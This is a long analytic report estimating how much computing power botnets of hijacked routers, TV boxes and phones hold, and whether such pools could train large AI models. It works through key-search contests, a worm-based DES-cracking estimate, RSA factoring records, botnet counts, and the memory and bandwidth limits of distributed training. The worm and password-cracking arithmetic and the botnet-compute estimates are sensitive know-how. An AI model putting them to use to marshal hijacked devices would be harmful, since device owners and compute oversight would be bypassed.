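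Five months later, the EFF did far better with a single machine, built for under $250,000 to prove that DES was unsafe. According to Rambus, it had 29 circuit boards with 64 custom chips on each, and one PC coordinated the search. Its 1,856 chips together averaged 88.8 billion keys per second, over two and a half times distributed.net's peak that February. Each chip did the work of nearly fifty PCs of the kind DESCHALL's volunteers used. So even when a job divides perfectly, a small number of well-suited chips can beat a very large number of ordinary ones.

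The EFF and distributed.net worked together on the last DES contest, in January 1999. By Clayton's figures, they averaged 199 billion keys per second. The EFF machine supplied 88.8 billion of that, and nearly 100,000 PCs supplied the remaining 110 billion or so. The EFF machine's custom chips did not have to match the PCs in any way, because they never had to synchronize their work.

Longer keys soon outweighed these gains. The 64-bit RC5 search took about 470 times as many trials as the 56-bit one, partly because the volunteers had worse luck. The network had become about 66 times as fast, so the search took seven times as long. It had 331,252 participants, according to *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002). An ordinary PC in Tokyo returned the key on 14 July 2002, but nobody noticed for four weeks because of a faulty script on the coordinator's side. Almost twenty years later,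 in *Still unsolved*, Schmeh knew of no key longer than 64 bits that anyone had found by trying every value.

distributed.net has been working on the 72-bit key since December 2002. By 18 March 2026 it had tested 15.691% of the values, up from 15.200% on 1 January. That works out at about 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> keys per second, at which rate testing the rest would take another 36 years. The network is only about 13 times as fast as it was at its 64-bit peak, despite more than two decades of better hardware. Graphics chips were doing over 95% of its daily work by mid-2025, a share very like the one they supplied at Folding@home.

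### Household devices as codebreakers

The idea of searching for keys on household electronics is older than any of these contests. Jean-Jacques Quisquater and Yvo Desmedt presented it at a cryptography conference in 1987 and published it in 1991 as the "Chinese Lotto", as they recall in *The relevance of the Chinese Lotto* (2012). In this thought experiment, manufacturers would build a key-testing chip into consumer devices such as television sets, each set would test its own share of the keys, and the owner of the set that found the right key would win a prize.

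Leech (2003), in *Chinese Lottery Cryptanalysis Revisited*, updated the idea for the internet. His memo, also known as RFC 3607, replaces the special chips with ordinary computers infected by a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. It is the closest published ancestor of the botnet analogy, and its arithmetic is easy to follow:

1. **Machines.** The internet had about 20 million computers in 1995, and Leech assumed that the number doubled every three years. By 2002 that gives about 100.8 million. He assumed that the worm infected 0.5% of them, or 503,968.
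2. **Speed of each.** A fast computer in 1995 could test about 50,000 DES keys per second. Doubling every 18 months multiplies this by 25.4 by 2002. Leech then took 45% of the result, since not every computer is a fast one, which leaves about 571,000 keys per second.
3. **Speed of the pool.** 503,968 × 571,000 ≈ 2.88 × 10<sup>11</sup> keys per second.
4. **Time.** 2<sup>55</sup> / (2.88 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 125,000 seconds, or 1.45 days on average.

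The weakest input is the 0.5%, which is assumed rather than measured. It isn't absurd, since Leech could cite a real worm, Code Red v2, that infected more than 350,000 computers in 14 hours in 2001. His speeds look too low, if anything, because the same formula gives about 57,000 keys per second for an average computer in 1997, when DESCHALL's machines averaged nearly nine times that using only idle time. Even if the result is off by a factor of ten, a pool of this size would have found a DES key within about two weeks.

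Leech's program also prints a time of 218 days for a 64-bit key used with MD5, a different algorithm. That is the time to test every key, but his DES figure is an average, so the comparable MD5 figure is 109 days. Published search times often mix averages with full-search times.

Leech reports that by February 2003, at least one worm in circulation carried a program for cracking DES across many computers. He does not report that this worm ever found a key.

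### What a longer key costs

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so doubling the pool makes up for exactly one bit. If Leech's pool keeps the same speed, each bit added to the key doubles the time needed to search every possible key.

| Key length | Average time, Leech's pool | Average time, twice the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 1.45 days | 17 hours |
| 64 bits | 1 year | 6 months |
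| 72 bits | 260 years | 130 years |
| 128 bits | 1.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> years | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> years |

The last row matters most today, because the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. Finding a 128-bit key would take, on average, more than a billion times the age of the universe. To cut that to 1.45 days, Leech's worm would have to infect about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> computers, 2<sup>72</sup> times as many. Even if a camera were as fast as one of his PCs, a botnet of 700,000 devices, the size reported for Aisuru, could search keys less than half a bit longer than his pool could in the same time.

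Far more powerful pools of machines would also take too long to find a key. *Verifiable brute force strength*, an online table of computing speeds, puts the whole Bitcoin network at 2<sup>69.4</sup> operations per second in February 2025. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't test AES keys, but if they could test one per operation, the network would need about 7 billion years on average to find a 128-bit key.

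Quisquater and Desmedt came to the same conclusion about their own idea in 2012. They called it irrelevant to DES, which others had already broken, and irrelevant to AES because the key is too long. They did find one remaining use, cracking passwords, because many are short. If a password resembles English, each character adds only about 5 bits, so a twelve-character password has about 2<sup>60</sup> possibilities. They estimated that one graphics chip would need eight years to try them all. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about three days. So it makes sense that the botnet advertised on an underground forum offers password cracking.

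A job that divides perfectly runs a thousand times as fast on a thousand machines as on one of them, but that may still be far too slow to be practical.

### Factoring, where only part of the work divides

Key search requires far less communication between machines than AI training does, and breaking RSA encryption falls between the two. RSA relies on very large numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor such a number into its primes can read the messages it protects. The best method for factoring numbers this large on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Its two most computationally demanding stages behave very differently when split across many machines.

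In the sieving stage, machines look for billions of small arithmetic facts about the number, called relations. Each machine can search its own region alone, much as in key search. The matrix stage then combines the relations by solving an enormous system of equations. To do this, the program repeatedly multiplies a huge table of numbers by a long list, using each result as the list for the next multiplication. Machines that share this work have to exchange parts of the list at every step, which requires a fast network.

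The teams that set factoring records have divided the work accordingly. For RSA-155, a 512-bit number, Clayton lists 292 machines plus a Cray supercomputer for the last stage. The team that factored RSA-768 in 2009 sieved on many hundreds of machines but ran the matrix stage on a few clusters. It also did more sieving than necessary, because extra relations make the matrix easier to solve. This increased the total work but reduced the part that needs close communication between machines.

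*New RSA number factored* points out that RSA-260 is larger than RSA-768 because the 260 refers to decimal digits (862 bits) and the 768 refers to bits.

RSA-250, also named for its number of digits, was factored in 2020. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the computation used tens of thousands of machines around the world and took 2,700 core-years, a core-year being one processor core running for a year. *RSA-250 Factored* breaks this down into 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the matrix stage. Even if a botnet had done all the sieving instantly, the matrix stage would still have required 250 core-years on closely connected machines, so the job would have been at most eleven times faster than doing everything on one cluster.

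The proportions were almost the same when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 in September 2026. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, sieving took 3,813 of about 4,900 GPU-days, and the matrix stage took 467. The matrix had about 656 million rows. Lu used GPU clusters and finished in about two weeks.

Before Lu explained his method, Hall (2026) guessed in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had tried random primes until one divided the number evenly. Such a pure key search would have split perfectly among any number of machines, but it would have been hopeless because there are about 3 × 10<sup>127</sup> primes with 130 digits. The number field sieve is harder to distribute but requires vastly less work. The method that divides best among weak machines may therefore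 be very inefficient.

Lu's record lasted sixteen days, until Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 on 19 September with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed this as the record on 1 December. The 2048-bit numbers now in common use are still far too large to factor.

The LCS35 puzzle is at the opposite extreme from key search, because its designer made it so that extra machines would not help. It is a long chain of squarings, each starting from the result of the one before. Clayton notes that the designer chose the chain's length to make a solution possible by 2033, 35 years after setting the puzzle. A Belgian programmer solved it in 2019, after running one ordinary processor core for about three and a half years.

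### The same pool on a different task

distributed.net's 331,252 volunteers could search for an RC5 key in parallel, but the same machines and connections would have been less useful on other problems. On LCS35, which requires a long chain of squarings done one after another, they would have been no faster than their best single computer. On RSA-250, they could have done the sieving but would have got stuck on the linear algebra that follows.

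Perfect scaling comes from the task rather than from the pool of machines running it. This is easy to miss because news stories about a broken key usually give the number of machines but leave out how little they had to communicate. An assessor can test for perfect scaling by asking whether one machine could finish its whole share with all the others switched off. A machine testing a range of keys could, but a machine helping to train a model would get no further than its next synchronisation.

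## How much computing a pool of hijacked devices holds

On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Assuming each box performed 10 billion operations per second, the whole network would have had about as much usable computing power as 33 H100 chips in a data centre.

The computing power of a pool of hijacked devices is estimated from how many devices there are, how fast each one is and how much of the time it is available. Security researchers publish plenty of figures for the number of devices, but many of them count something else.

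### Counting devices

Mirai, the first widely known IoT botnet, knocked several prominent websites offline in late 2016. It consisted mainly of routers, cameras and digital video recorders. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months by watching for its distinctive traffic across 4.7 million internet addresses. They counted the infected devices active at the start of every hour. By that measure, Mirai settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices and peaked at about 600,000.

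Over the same seven months, researchers saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the botnet's peak size. Internet providers often give a home a new address, so one camera can appear under dozens of addresses. Counting addresses therefore overstates a botnet's size more the longer researchers watch it.

Kimwolf, a botnet of TV boxes, shows the same effect within days. In December 2025 the Chinese security laboratory XLab logged devices that tried to contact one of the botnet's servers. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports about 1.36 million addresses on the first day, 1.83 million on the second and 1.5 million on the third, but 2.7 million different addresses over the three days together. XLab reasoned that it could see only part of the network and that many owners switch their boxes off at night. From this it estimated that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices, which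 is a sensible judgement but not a direct count.

Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of devices, because all the devices in a home usually share one public address. CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* quotes an engineer at Black Lotus Labs who says the botnets his company can see include nearly 60 million addresses, and that the true number of devices is much higher. Lumen, the lab's parent company, gives a figure of close to 20 million addresses a day in its own report, but this covers only botnets that relay other people's traffic, which may explain most of the difference.

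Adding up the sizes of separate botnets can count the same device more than once, because one device often carries several infections and operators sell access to each other's devices. Lumen describes how an operator with 500,000 devices can offer customers five million. When Lumen looked up the victims of one botnet, G3Proxy, in a commercial database, nearly three quarters of them were also listed under a different network, NetNut.

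Some headline figures are totals for a botnet's whole life. Sality, a botnet of Windows PCs, began in 2003. CircleID reports that investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to it, and that it had up to a million machines at its peak. When the authorities disrupted it in August 2026, it could reach just over 15,000 machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure*. Similarly, the 369,000 devices in Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* are the total that the SocksEscort network infected in 16 years.

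| Botnet | Mostly made of | Reported size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Cameras, routers, video recorders | 600,000 | Devices active in the same hour, at the peak |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | TVs and other Android devices | Over 10 million | Devices compromised |
| Kimwolf, December 2025 | TV boxes | Over 1.8 million | Estimate based on addresses seen in one day |
| SocksEscort, until 2026 | Routers and IoT devices | 369,000 | All devices infected in 16 years |
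| NetNut, July 2026 | Smart TVs and streaming boxes | At least 2 million | Google's estimate of devices |
| Sality, August 2026 | Windows PCs | Over 15,000 | Machines within reach at the takedown |
| XCPE, November 2026 | TV boxes | Over 1.3 million | Devices enrolled |

Google (2026) says the size of networks like NetNut is "extremely challenging" to estimate. Its figure of at least 2 million devices is higher than the 1.5 million addresses Lumen saw on an average day. Both could be right, since some devices share an address and others are switched off on a given day.

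### The XCPE figure

Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) counts 1.3 million set-top boxes in the botnet. Google expects the operation to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices, but those belong to other malware families and were never part of XCPE, as Zorz explains in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026). XCPE's criminal customers also ran those devices, which lost contact because Google took down the customers' servers too. Articles that give XCPE 11 million devices have mistakenly added the two numbers together.

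The smaller number may well be too low. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient took part in the operation, called it "highly conservative" in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026). *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company TrendAI found 41,651 affected devices in South Africa between June and October. That is about 3% of 1.3 million, close to South Africa's share of Kimwolf, so the two sets of figures are roughly consistent. The count covers five months, though, and some of those boxes may never have been on at the same time.

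Nearly all the devices were TV boxes, but Google also found karaoke machines, digital signs and some telehealth equipment. Google attributes XCPE to Videostrong Technology, which made many of the boxes.

### What operators do with the devices

Videostrong sold other criminals access to the boxes, and those criminals' main businesses were advertising fraud and residential proxies. In advertising fraud, the boxes load advertisements that nobody sees, and the advertisers pay for the views. Residential proxies are relays in people's homes, like those Aisuru's operators rent out. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers using addresses it suspected belonged to NetNut.

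Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports that BadBox 2.0 carried out large-scale advertising fraud. Kimwolf mostly relayed traffic, but its operators also used it to flood websites until they stopped responding. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* counts more than 300,000 such attacks by four botnets, including Kimwolf and Aisuru, that together had three million devices.

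All of these businesses need a home's internet address or connection but little computing power, so a device with a very slow processor is worth about as much to the operator as a fast one.

Cryptocurrency mining pays directly for computing, so the operators of a botnet of household devices would have a good reason to mine if the botnet held a lot of valuable computing. Gibson's list of XCPE's sources of income includes reselling bandwidth, delivering video, advertising fraud and, in earlier versions, installing paid apps, but not mining. The botnet described in Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* did mine cryptocurrency, but it ran on Windows computers.

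Simple arithmetic suggests why. Bitcoin miners compete by making trial calculations, and the network releases about 450 new bitcoins a day, which miners receive roughly in proportion to their share of the trials. In February 2025 all miners together made about 7.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> trials per second. Suppose that each of 1.3 million boxes managed 10 million, which is probably generous. Then:

1. The botnet makes 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> trials per second.
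2. Its share of the total is about 1.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.
3. It earns about 0.0000075 bitcoins a day, or 75 cents at a price of $100,000 per bitcoin.

Bitcoin is the worst case for mining on hijacked devices, because Bitcoin miners use chips that only mine. Some other currencies favour ordinary processors and would pay better. Even so, the operators of the big TV-box botnets seem to have found that a home's internet connection is worth more to them than the TV box's processor.

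### What one device offers

"IoT device" covers machines whose speeds differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and phones are faster again.

| Device | Arithmetic speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or router | About 1 billion FLOP/s (assumed, generous for many) | Usually 32 to 512 MB in total |
| Cheap TV box | About 40 billion FLOP/s at peak | Often 1 or 2 GB in total |
| Recent phone | 5 to 7 trillion FLOP/s at peak | 8 to 12 GB in total, about 512 MB usable by one app |

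Antonakakis and colleagues describe the devices Mirai infected, such as cameras and routers, as among the least powerful on the internet. A typical device has a small processor that runs at a billion cycles per second or less. Many cheap routers have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so their software builds each operation from many simpler ones. Assuming one operation per cycle is therefore optimistic. At that rate and a billion cycles per second, the 700,000 devices reported for Aisuru would together reach 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is less than two H100s deliver in normal use.

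Attackers also target these weak devices most. Among the attacks that the security company Zscaler blocked for its customers in the year to August 2026, routers and cameras drew more than 93% of those aimed at specific device types (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*).

**TV boxes.** A TV box has to decode video and run apps, so it is considerably faster. The X96Q, one of the models in which XLab found Kimwolf, has a processor with four cores of a common type, the ARM Cortex-A53, and comes with 1 or 2 GB of memory. Each core can complete at most eight ordinary-precision operations per cycle. At an assumed 1.25 billion cycles per second, the peak is

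4 cores × 8 operations × 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second = 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

The small graphics unit in such a box might add roughly as much again. But a processor reaches its peak only if it never waits for data, and a cheap box with slow memory and no fan runs well below that. A sustained speed of 10 billion FLOP/s, a quarter of the peak, is a reasonable assumption for a rough estimate.

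**Phones.** *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for volunteers to train models on phones and laptops. It lists phones at 5 to 7 trillion FLOP/s, over a hundred times the peak of the TV box's processor, but considers only devices that have special circuits for AI and are charging. The same comparison lists the A100, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100, at 312 trillion FLOP/s.

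The phone figures are peaks too. Xue and colleagues list part of a training step as taking 3.9 seconds on a phone rated at 5 trillion FLOP/s and 0.063 seconds on an A100. The A100 is about 62 times as fast as the phone by both its rating and these times. When real programs run on such different machines, their speeds almost never match the ratio of the ratings so closely, so the times look calculated from peak speeds rather than measured.

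A program can use only part of a device's memory. Xue and colleagues put the limit for one phone app at about 512 MB, regardless of the phone's total memory, and say that a laptop sold with 32 to 64 GB often has 10 GB or less to spare. A TV box has one or two gigabytes, which its operating system and the owner's apps also need. Training a large model takes hundreds of gigabytes or more, so no single device here has enough memory to do it.

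The upload speed depends mostly on the home connection, which a camera, a TV box and a phone in the same house all share. Xue and colleagues give typical speeds of 5 to 10 megabytes per second for uploading and 10 to 100 for downloading. Botnet attacks provide a rough check, because a device that floods a website sends data as fast as it can:

- Mirai's first big attack exceeded 600 gigabits per second. Spread over 200,000 to 300,000 devices, that is 2 to 3 megabits per second each, or at most 0.4 megabytes.
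- Some attacks by Kimwolf and its relatives reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Spread over 1.8 million devices, that is about 17 megabits per second each, or 2 megabytes.

Both results are below the range that Xue and colleagues give. They may be too low, because some devices probably took no part in the attacks, but they still suggest that 5 to 10 megabytes per second is optimistic for hijacked devices worldwide.

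### Adding up the pool

The XCPE estimate takes three steps.

1. **Speed of the pool.** 1.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> boxes × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s = 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.
2. **H100-equivalents.** At 40% use an H100 delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the pool is worth 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 33 of them.
3. **Time.** To perform 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the pool needs 10<sup>23</sup> / (1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or 89 days.

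The third step assumes that the work divides perfectly, as in a key search, and that no box stops running. Under the same assumptions, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 24 years and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 244 years.

The result varies considerably with the inputs, so the table below repeats the calculation with other speeds and with ten times as many boxes. A pool of thirteen million boxes is conceivable, since BadBox 2.0 had over 10 million devices and Lumen sees nearly 10 million addresses a day in IPIDEA, the largest proxy botnet it tracks.

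| Pool | H100-equivalents | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 cameras and routers at 1 billion FLOP/s | 2 | 4.5 years | 450 years | 4,500 years |
| 1.3 million boxes at 10 billion | 33 | 89 days | 24 years | 244 years |
| 1.3 million boxes at 40 billion (peak) | 130 | 22 days | 6 years | 61 years |
| 13 million boxes at 10 billion | 325 | 9 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |
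| 13 million boxes at 40 billion (peak) | 1,300 | 2 days | 7 months | 6 years |
| 1.3 million phones at 5 trillion (peak) | 16,000 | 4 hours | 18 days | 6 months |

A pool like XCPE could therefore, in theory, reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a few months. The EU's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose at that level, but it is a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thousandth of California's. It is also cheap to reach legally, since renting enough H100 time costs about $140,000 at the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

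Ten times as many boxes could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in seven months, but only if every box ran at its peak day and night. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take six years, by which time the devices would be obsolete and the model very probably would be too.

Phones are an exception to the claim that household devices are too slow to reach the threshold. Based on peak speeds alone, 1.3 million phones could reach California's threshold in half a year. Using them only while idle, which Xue and colleagues put at about eight hours a day, would extend that to a year and a half. XCPE, Kimwolf and NetNut also consist mostly of TV equipment, which is far slower than phones. The stronger objections to a pool of phones concern memory and communication rather than speed.

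### A check against Folding@home

Folding@home is a useful check because its peak speed in 2020 came from machines that really did the work. Splitting that speed between graphics chips and ordinary processors as Kryś and colleagues do gives a rough average for each kind:

- Graphics chips: 0.94 × 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> / 280,000 ≈ 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s each.
- Ordinary processors: 0.06 × 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> / 4.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s each.

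These averages are approximate because the chip counts and the peak speed may come from different days. The 4.8 million may also be processor cores rather than whole processors, in which case each computer contributed several times as much.

The second average supports the assumption about TV boxes. If the processor in a volunteer's PC supplied about 30 billion FLOP/s, then 10 billion for a cheap box is the right order of magnitude, though perhaps slightly high. The first average casts doubt on the figure for phones. A phone rated at 5 trillion FLOP/s would be more than half as fast as the average graphics chip in Folding@home, where many of the chips were large gaming cards that draw far more power than a phone could. The phone rating probably refers to less precise arithmetic under ideal conditions, so it isn't directly comparable to the Folding@home average.

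All 1.3 million XCPE boxes, at 10 billion FLOP/s each, would have about as much computing power as 1,600 of Folding@home's graphics chips. Matching Folding@home's peak would take about 240 million boxes, more than twenty times the size of the largest known botnets.

### Peak speeds and idle boxes

The most likely mistake at this step is to multiply the largest device count by the highest speed. For XCPE, someone might add Google's extra 10 million devices to the 1.3 million boxes and assume they all run at the peak speed of 40 billion FLOP/s. That would give about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, enough to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in eight and a half months.

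A more careful assessor would count only the 1.3 million boxes, assume that half are switched on at any moment, and use the sustained speed of 10 billion FLOP/s per box. That gives 6.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or about 16 H100s. At that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 49 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 70, though both start from the same announcement. Even the lower one leaves out the time the boxes would spend waiting for each other.

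## What each step of training must store and send

Devices that train one model together have to wait for each other because every step starts from numbers that all of them helped produce. The earlier one-number model, which multiplies its input by *w*, shows what goes wrong if they don't wait. Suppose *w* is again 2. Machine A has the same example as before, where the input 3 should give 12, and machine B has one where the input 1 should give 1.

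1. A's gradient is −36, as before.
2. B computes its gradient: 2 × (2 − 1) × 1 = 2.
3. They average the two, which gives −17, and both move *w* by one hundredth of that, to 2.17.

If they repeat these steps, both machines end up at 3.7, the value with the smallest total squared error on the two examples. If they work alone instead, each machine still computes correctly but improves a separate model, so A ends up at 4 and B at 1. Averaging those values gives 2.5, where the total squared error is 22.5, compared with 8.1 at 3.7.

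A late gradient causes a milder version of the same problem, because the other machines have since changed the numbers it was meant to correct. In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) warn that such "stale" gradients can significantly affect the finished model. Some methods let machines take many steps alone before merging their results, but this lowers the model's quality somewhat, and the machines still have to merge.

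Training programs can take fewer steps by processing more text in each one, but only up to a point. The text used in one step is called a batch. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs from the AI company Hugging Face, gives the usual batch size as 4 to 60 million tokens. As batches grow, each token improves the model less. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter in Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the gradient from a large batch is already almost free of noise, so more text hardly improves it.

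Training a large model therefore takes many sequential steps. DeepSeek v3 took about 235,000, with batches of 63 million tokens. To finish that many in 100 days, a pool would have to complete one step every 37 seconds, including all communication.

### Three ways to divide a model's training

| Method | Each machine holds | Machines exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | The whole gradient | Once per step |
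| Model parallelism, by layer | A few of the model's layers | Intermediate results and their gradients | Whenever a piece of text passes from one machine to the next |
| Model parallelism, within a layer | A slice of each layer | Partial results | About four times per layer in every step |

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across machines. Each machine computes a gradient from its own share of the text, the machines average their gradients, and all of them make the same update. The gradient has one entry for every parameter, so each machine must send more data when the model is larger.

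Model parallelism splits the model across machines. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. If each machine holds different layers, the first machine passes its results to the second, and so on up the stack, and the corrections then travel back down. How To Scale Your Model notes that this needs relatively little communication between machines but leaves the first machine idle for most of the step. Engineers reduce the idle time by sending many small pieces of text through the chain, one behind another.

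The other form of model parallelism splits each layer across machines. Most of a layer's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each machine can hold some of the rows or columns and compute part of the result. The machines must then combine their parts before the next calculation can start. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* counts two such exchanges per layer while the model makes its predictions, and computing the gradient takes two more.

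Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 126 layers, so dividing every layer would require about 500 exchanges per step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports network delays of up to tens of microseconds in Meta's data centre. A message between two homes typically takes tens of milliseconds, about a thousand times as long. At 50 milliseconds each, 500 exchanges would take 25 seconds even if the messages were empty, two thirds of the 37 seconds available.

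Meta combined all three methods. For most of the training, Meta divided each layer among 8 chips and the stack of layers among 16 groups of chips, so 128 chips held one copy of the model. With 16,384 chips, it could run 128 copies at once. The chips had 400 Gbit/s links, thousands of times as fast as a home connection. Even in this purpose-built data centre, the chips achieved only 38 to 43% of their peak speed, partly because of communication.

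### How much memory training needs

During training, a machine must store much more than the model. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives the usual requirement for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that small corrections don't get lost in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the most common update method, Adam, uses to choose the size of each correction

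That makes 16 bytes per parameter. The limit of 512 MB that Xue and colleagues give for one phone app is also a reasonable guess for a TV box with one or two gigabytes in total. A device with that much usable memory can hold a full copy of a model with

512 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes / 16 bytes ≈ 32 million parameters.

*How To Scale Your Model* uses a lower figure of 10 bytes per parameter, which leaves out the gradient and the precise copy. This raises the limit to about 51 million parameters. By either figure, a router with 32 MB of total memory could hold at most 2 or 3 million.

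A model this small could hardly reach a frontier threshold. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a model with 32 million parameters would need 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> tokens to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than 3,000 times as many as DeepSeek v3 used.

A sensible run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP uses a far larger model. An old rule of thumb recommends 20 training tokens per parameter. With *N* parameters, the total is then 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*<sup>2</sup>. Setting this equal to 10<sup>25</sup> gives

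*N* = √(10<sup>25</sup> / 120) ≈ 290 billion parameters,

which need 290 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 16 bytes ≈ 4.6 TB of memory.

Newer models use more text per parameter. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs about 200 billion parameters and 3.2 TB for the training state. A developer could train an even smaller model for longer, but with 70 billion parameters the training state would still take up 1.1 TB, or all the usable memory of more than 2,000 devices. With 290 billion, a single copy would need about 9,000 devices.

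These figures leave out the intermediate results that a machine keeps from its predictions until it has computed the gradient. Xue and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each takes 791 GB of memory, of which 731 GB is intermediate results. Programs can discard many of these results and recompute them later, which saves memory but adds work.

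Xue and colleagues calculate the least memory each device would need under different ways of dividing the training:

| Model | Data parallelism, 128 devices | By layer, 32 devices | Both, about 4,000 devices | Both, plus division within layers, over 8,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65 GB | 25 GB | 1 GB | 50 to 500 MB |
| Llama 2 13B | 128 GB | 48 GB | 3 GB | 64 MB to 1 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 688 GB | 224 GB | 14 GB | 140 MB to 5 GB |

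Data parallelism helps least, because every device still holds the whole model and only the intermediate results are split between devices. Only the last column includes figures below 512 MB, and its figures for the 70-billion-parameter model go up to 5 GB.

Dividing a model by layer stops helping once each machine has one layer. In Llama 3 405B, a single layer has roughly 3.2 billion parameters and needs about 51 GB, so it would have to be divided among about 100 devices. In Hugging Face's experiments, training slowed markedly when more than 8 chips shared a layer, because the chips then had to exchange data over slower links between servers. Google DeepMind's textbook gives a practical limit of 8 to 16 chips for most models, even on a data-centre network.

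Limited memory is therefore a more serious obstacle for household devices than low speed. A slow device could eventually finish its share of the arithmetic, but a device with too little memory can only take part if the model is divided within its layers, and that method depends most on a fast network.

### How long the messages take

Even if every device had enough memory for a full copy, data parallelism would run into the limits of home connections. Epoch AI works through the case of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, on machines that upload at 60 Mbit/s:

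1. **Number of updates.** 14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million per batch ≈ 235,000.
2. **Size of the message.** Each gradient entry takes 32 bits. Every machine sends a full gradient and receives one, so it transfers 2 × 671 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits.
3. **Time per update.** 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> / (60 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 720,000 seconds, or about 8 days.
4. **Total.** 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years.

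Most home connections download faster than they upload, but the calculation uses the upload speed for both. Correcting for this could at most halve the estimated time. But the assumed 60 Mbit/s is more than three times the 17 Mbit/s per device estimated from Kimwolf's largest attacks. Epoch AI presents the calculation as the simplest case and expects methods that cut traffic to shorten the time enormously. Those methods would have to cut traffic by a factor of about 19,000 to fit each update into 37 seconds.

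Epoch AI also turns the question around and asks how large a model can be if each synchronisation may take ten minutes:

60 × 10<sup>6</sup> bits per second × 600 seconds / 2 / 32 bits ≈ 600 million parameters.

Even this would be very slow. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens. When Meta trained small models to plan Llama 3, it used batches of 250,000 to 4 million tokens. With batches in that range, the run would take 3,000 to 48,000 steps, and synchronisation alone would take between three weeks and eleven months. A single H100 in normal use could do all the arithmetic in about 30 hours. The model also needs 9.6 GB of memory, far more than a TV box has.

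### Why a bigger pool stops helping

In data parallelism, adding machines gives each one less text to process per step, so computing takes less time. Each machine still has to send the whole gradient, which takes as long as before. Beyond a certain size, the pool spends almost all of each step sending gradients.

A TV box spends equal time communicating and computing when it processes about 1,800 tokens per step, regardless of the model. At Epoch AI's upload speed, communication takes 64 bits / (60 × 10<sup>6</sup> bits per second), or about 1.1 microseconds, per parameter. At 10 billion FLOP/s, computing takes 6 / 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or 0.6 nanoseconds, per parameter for each token.

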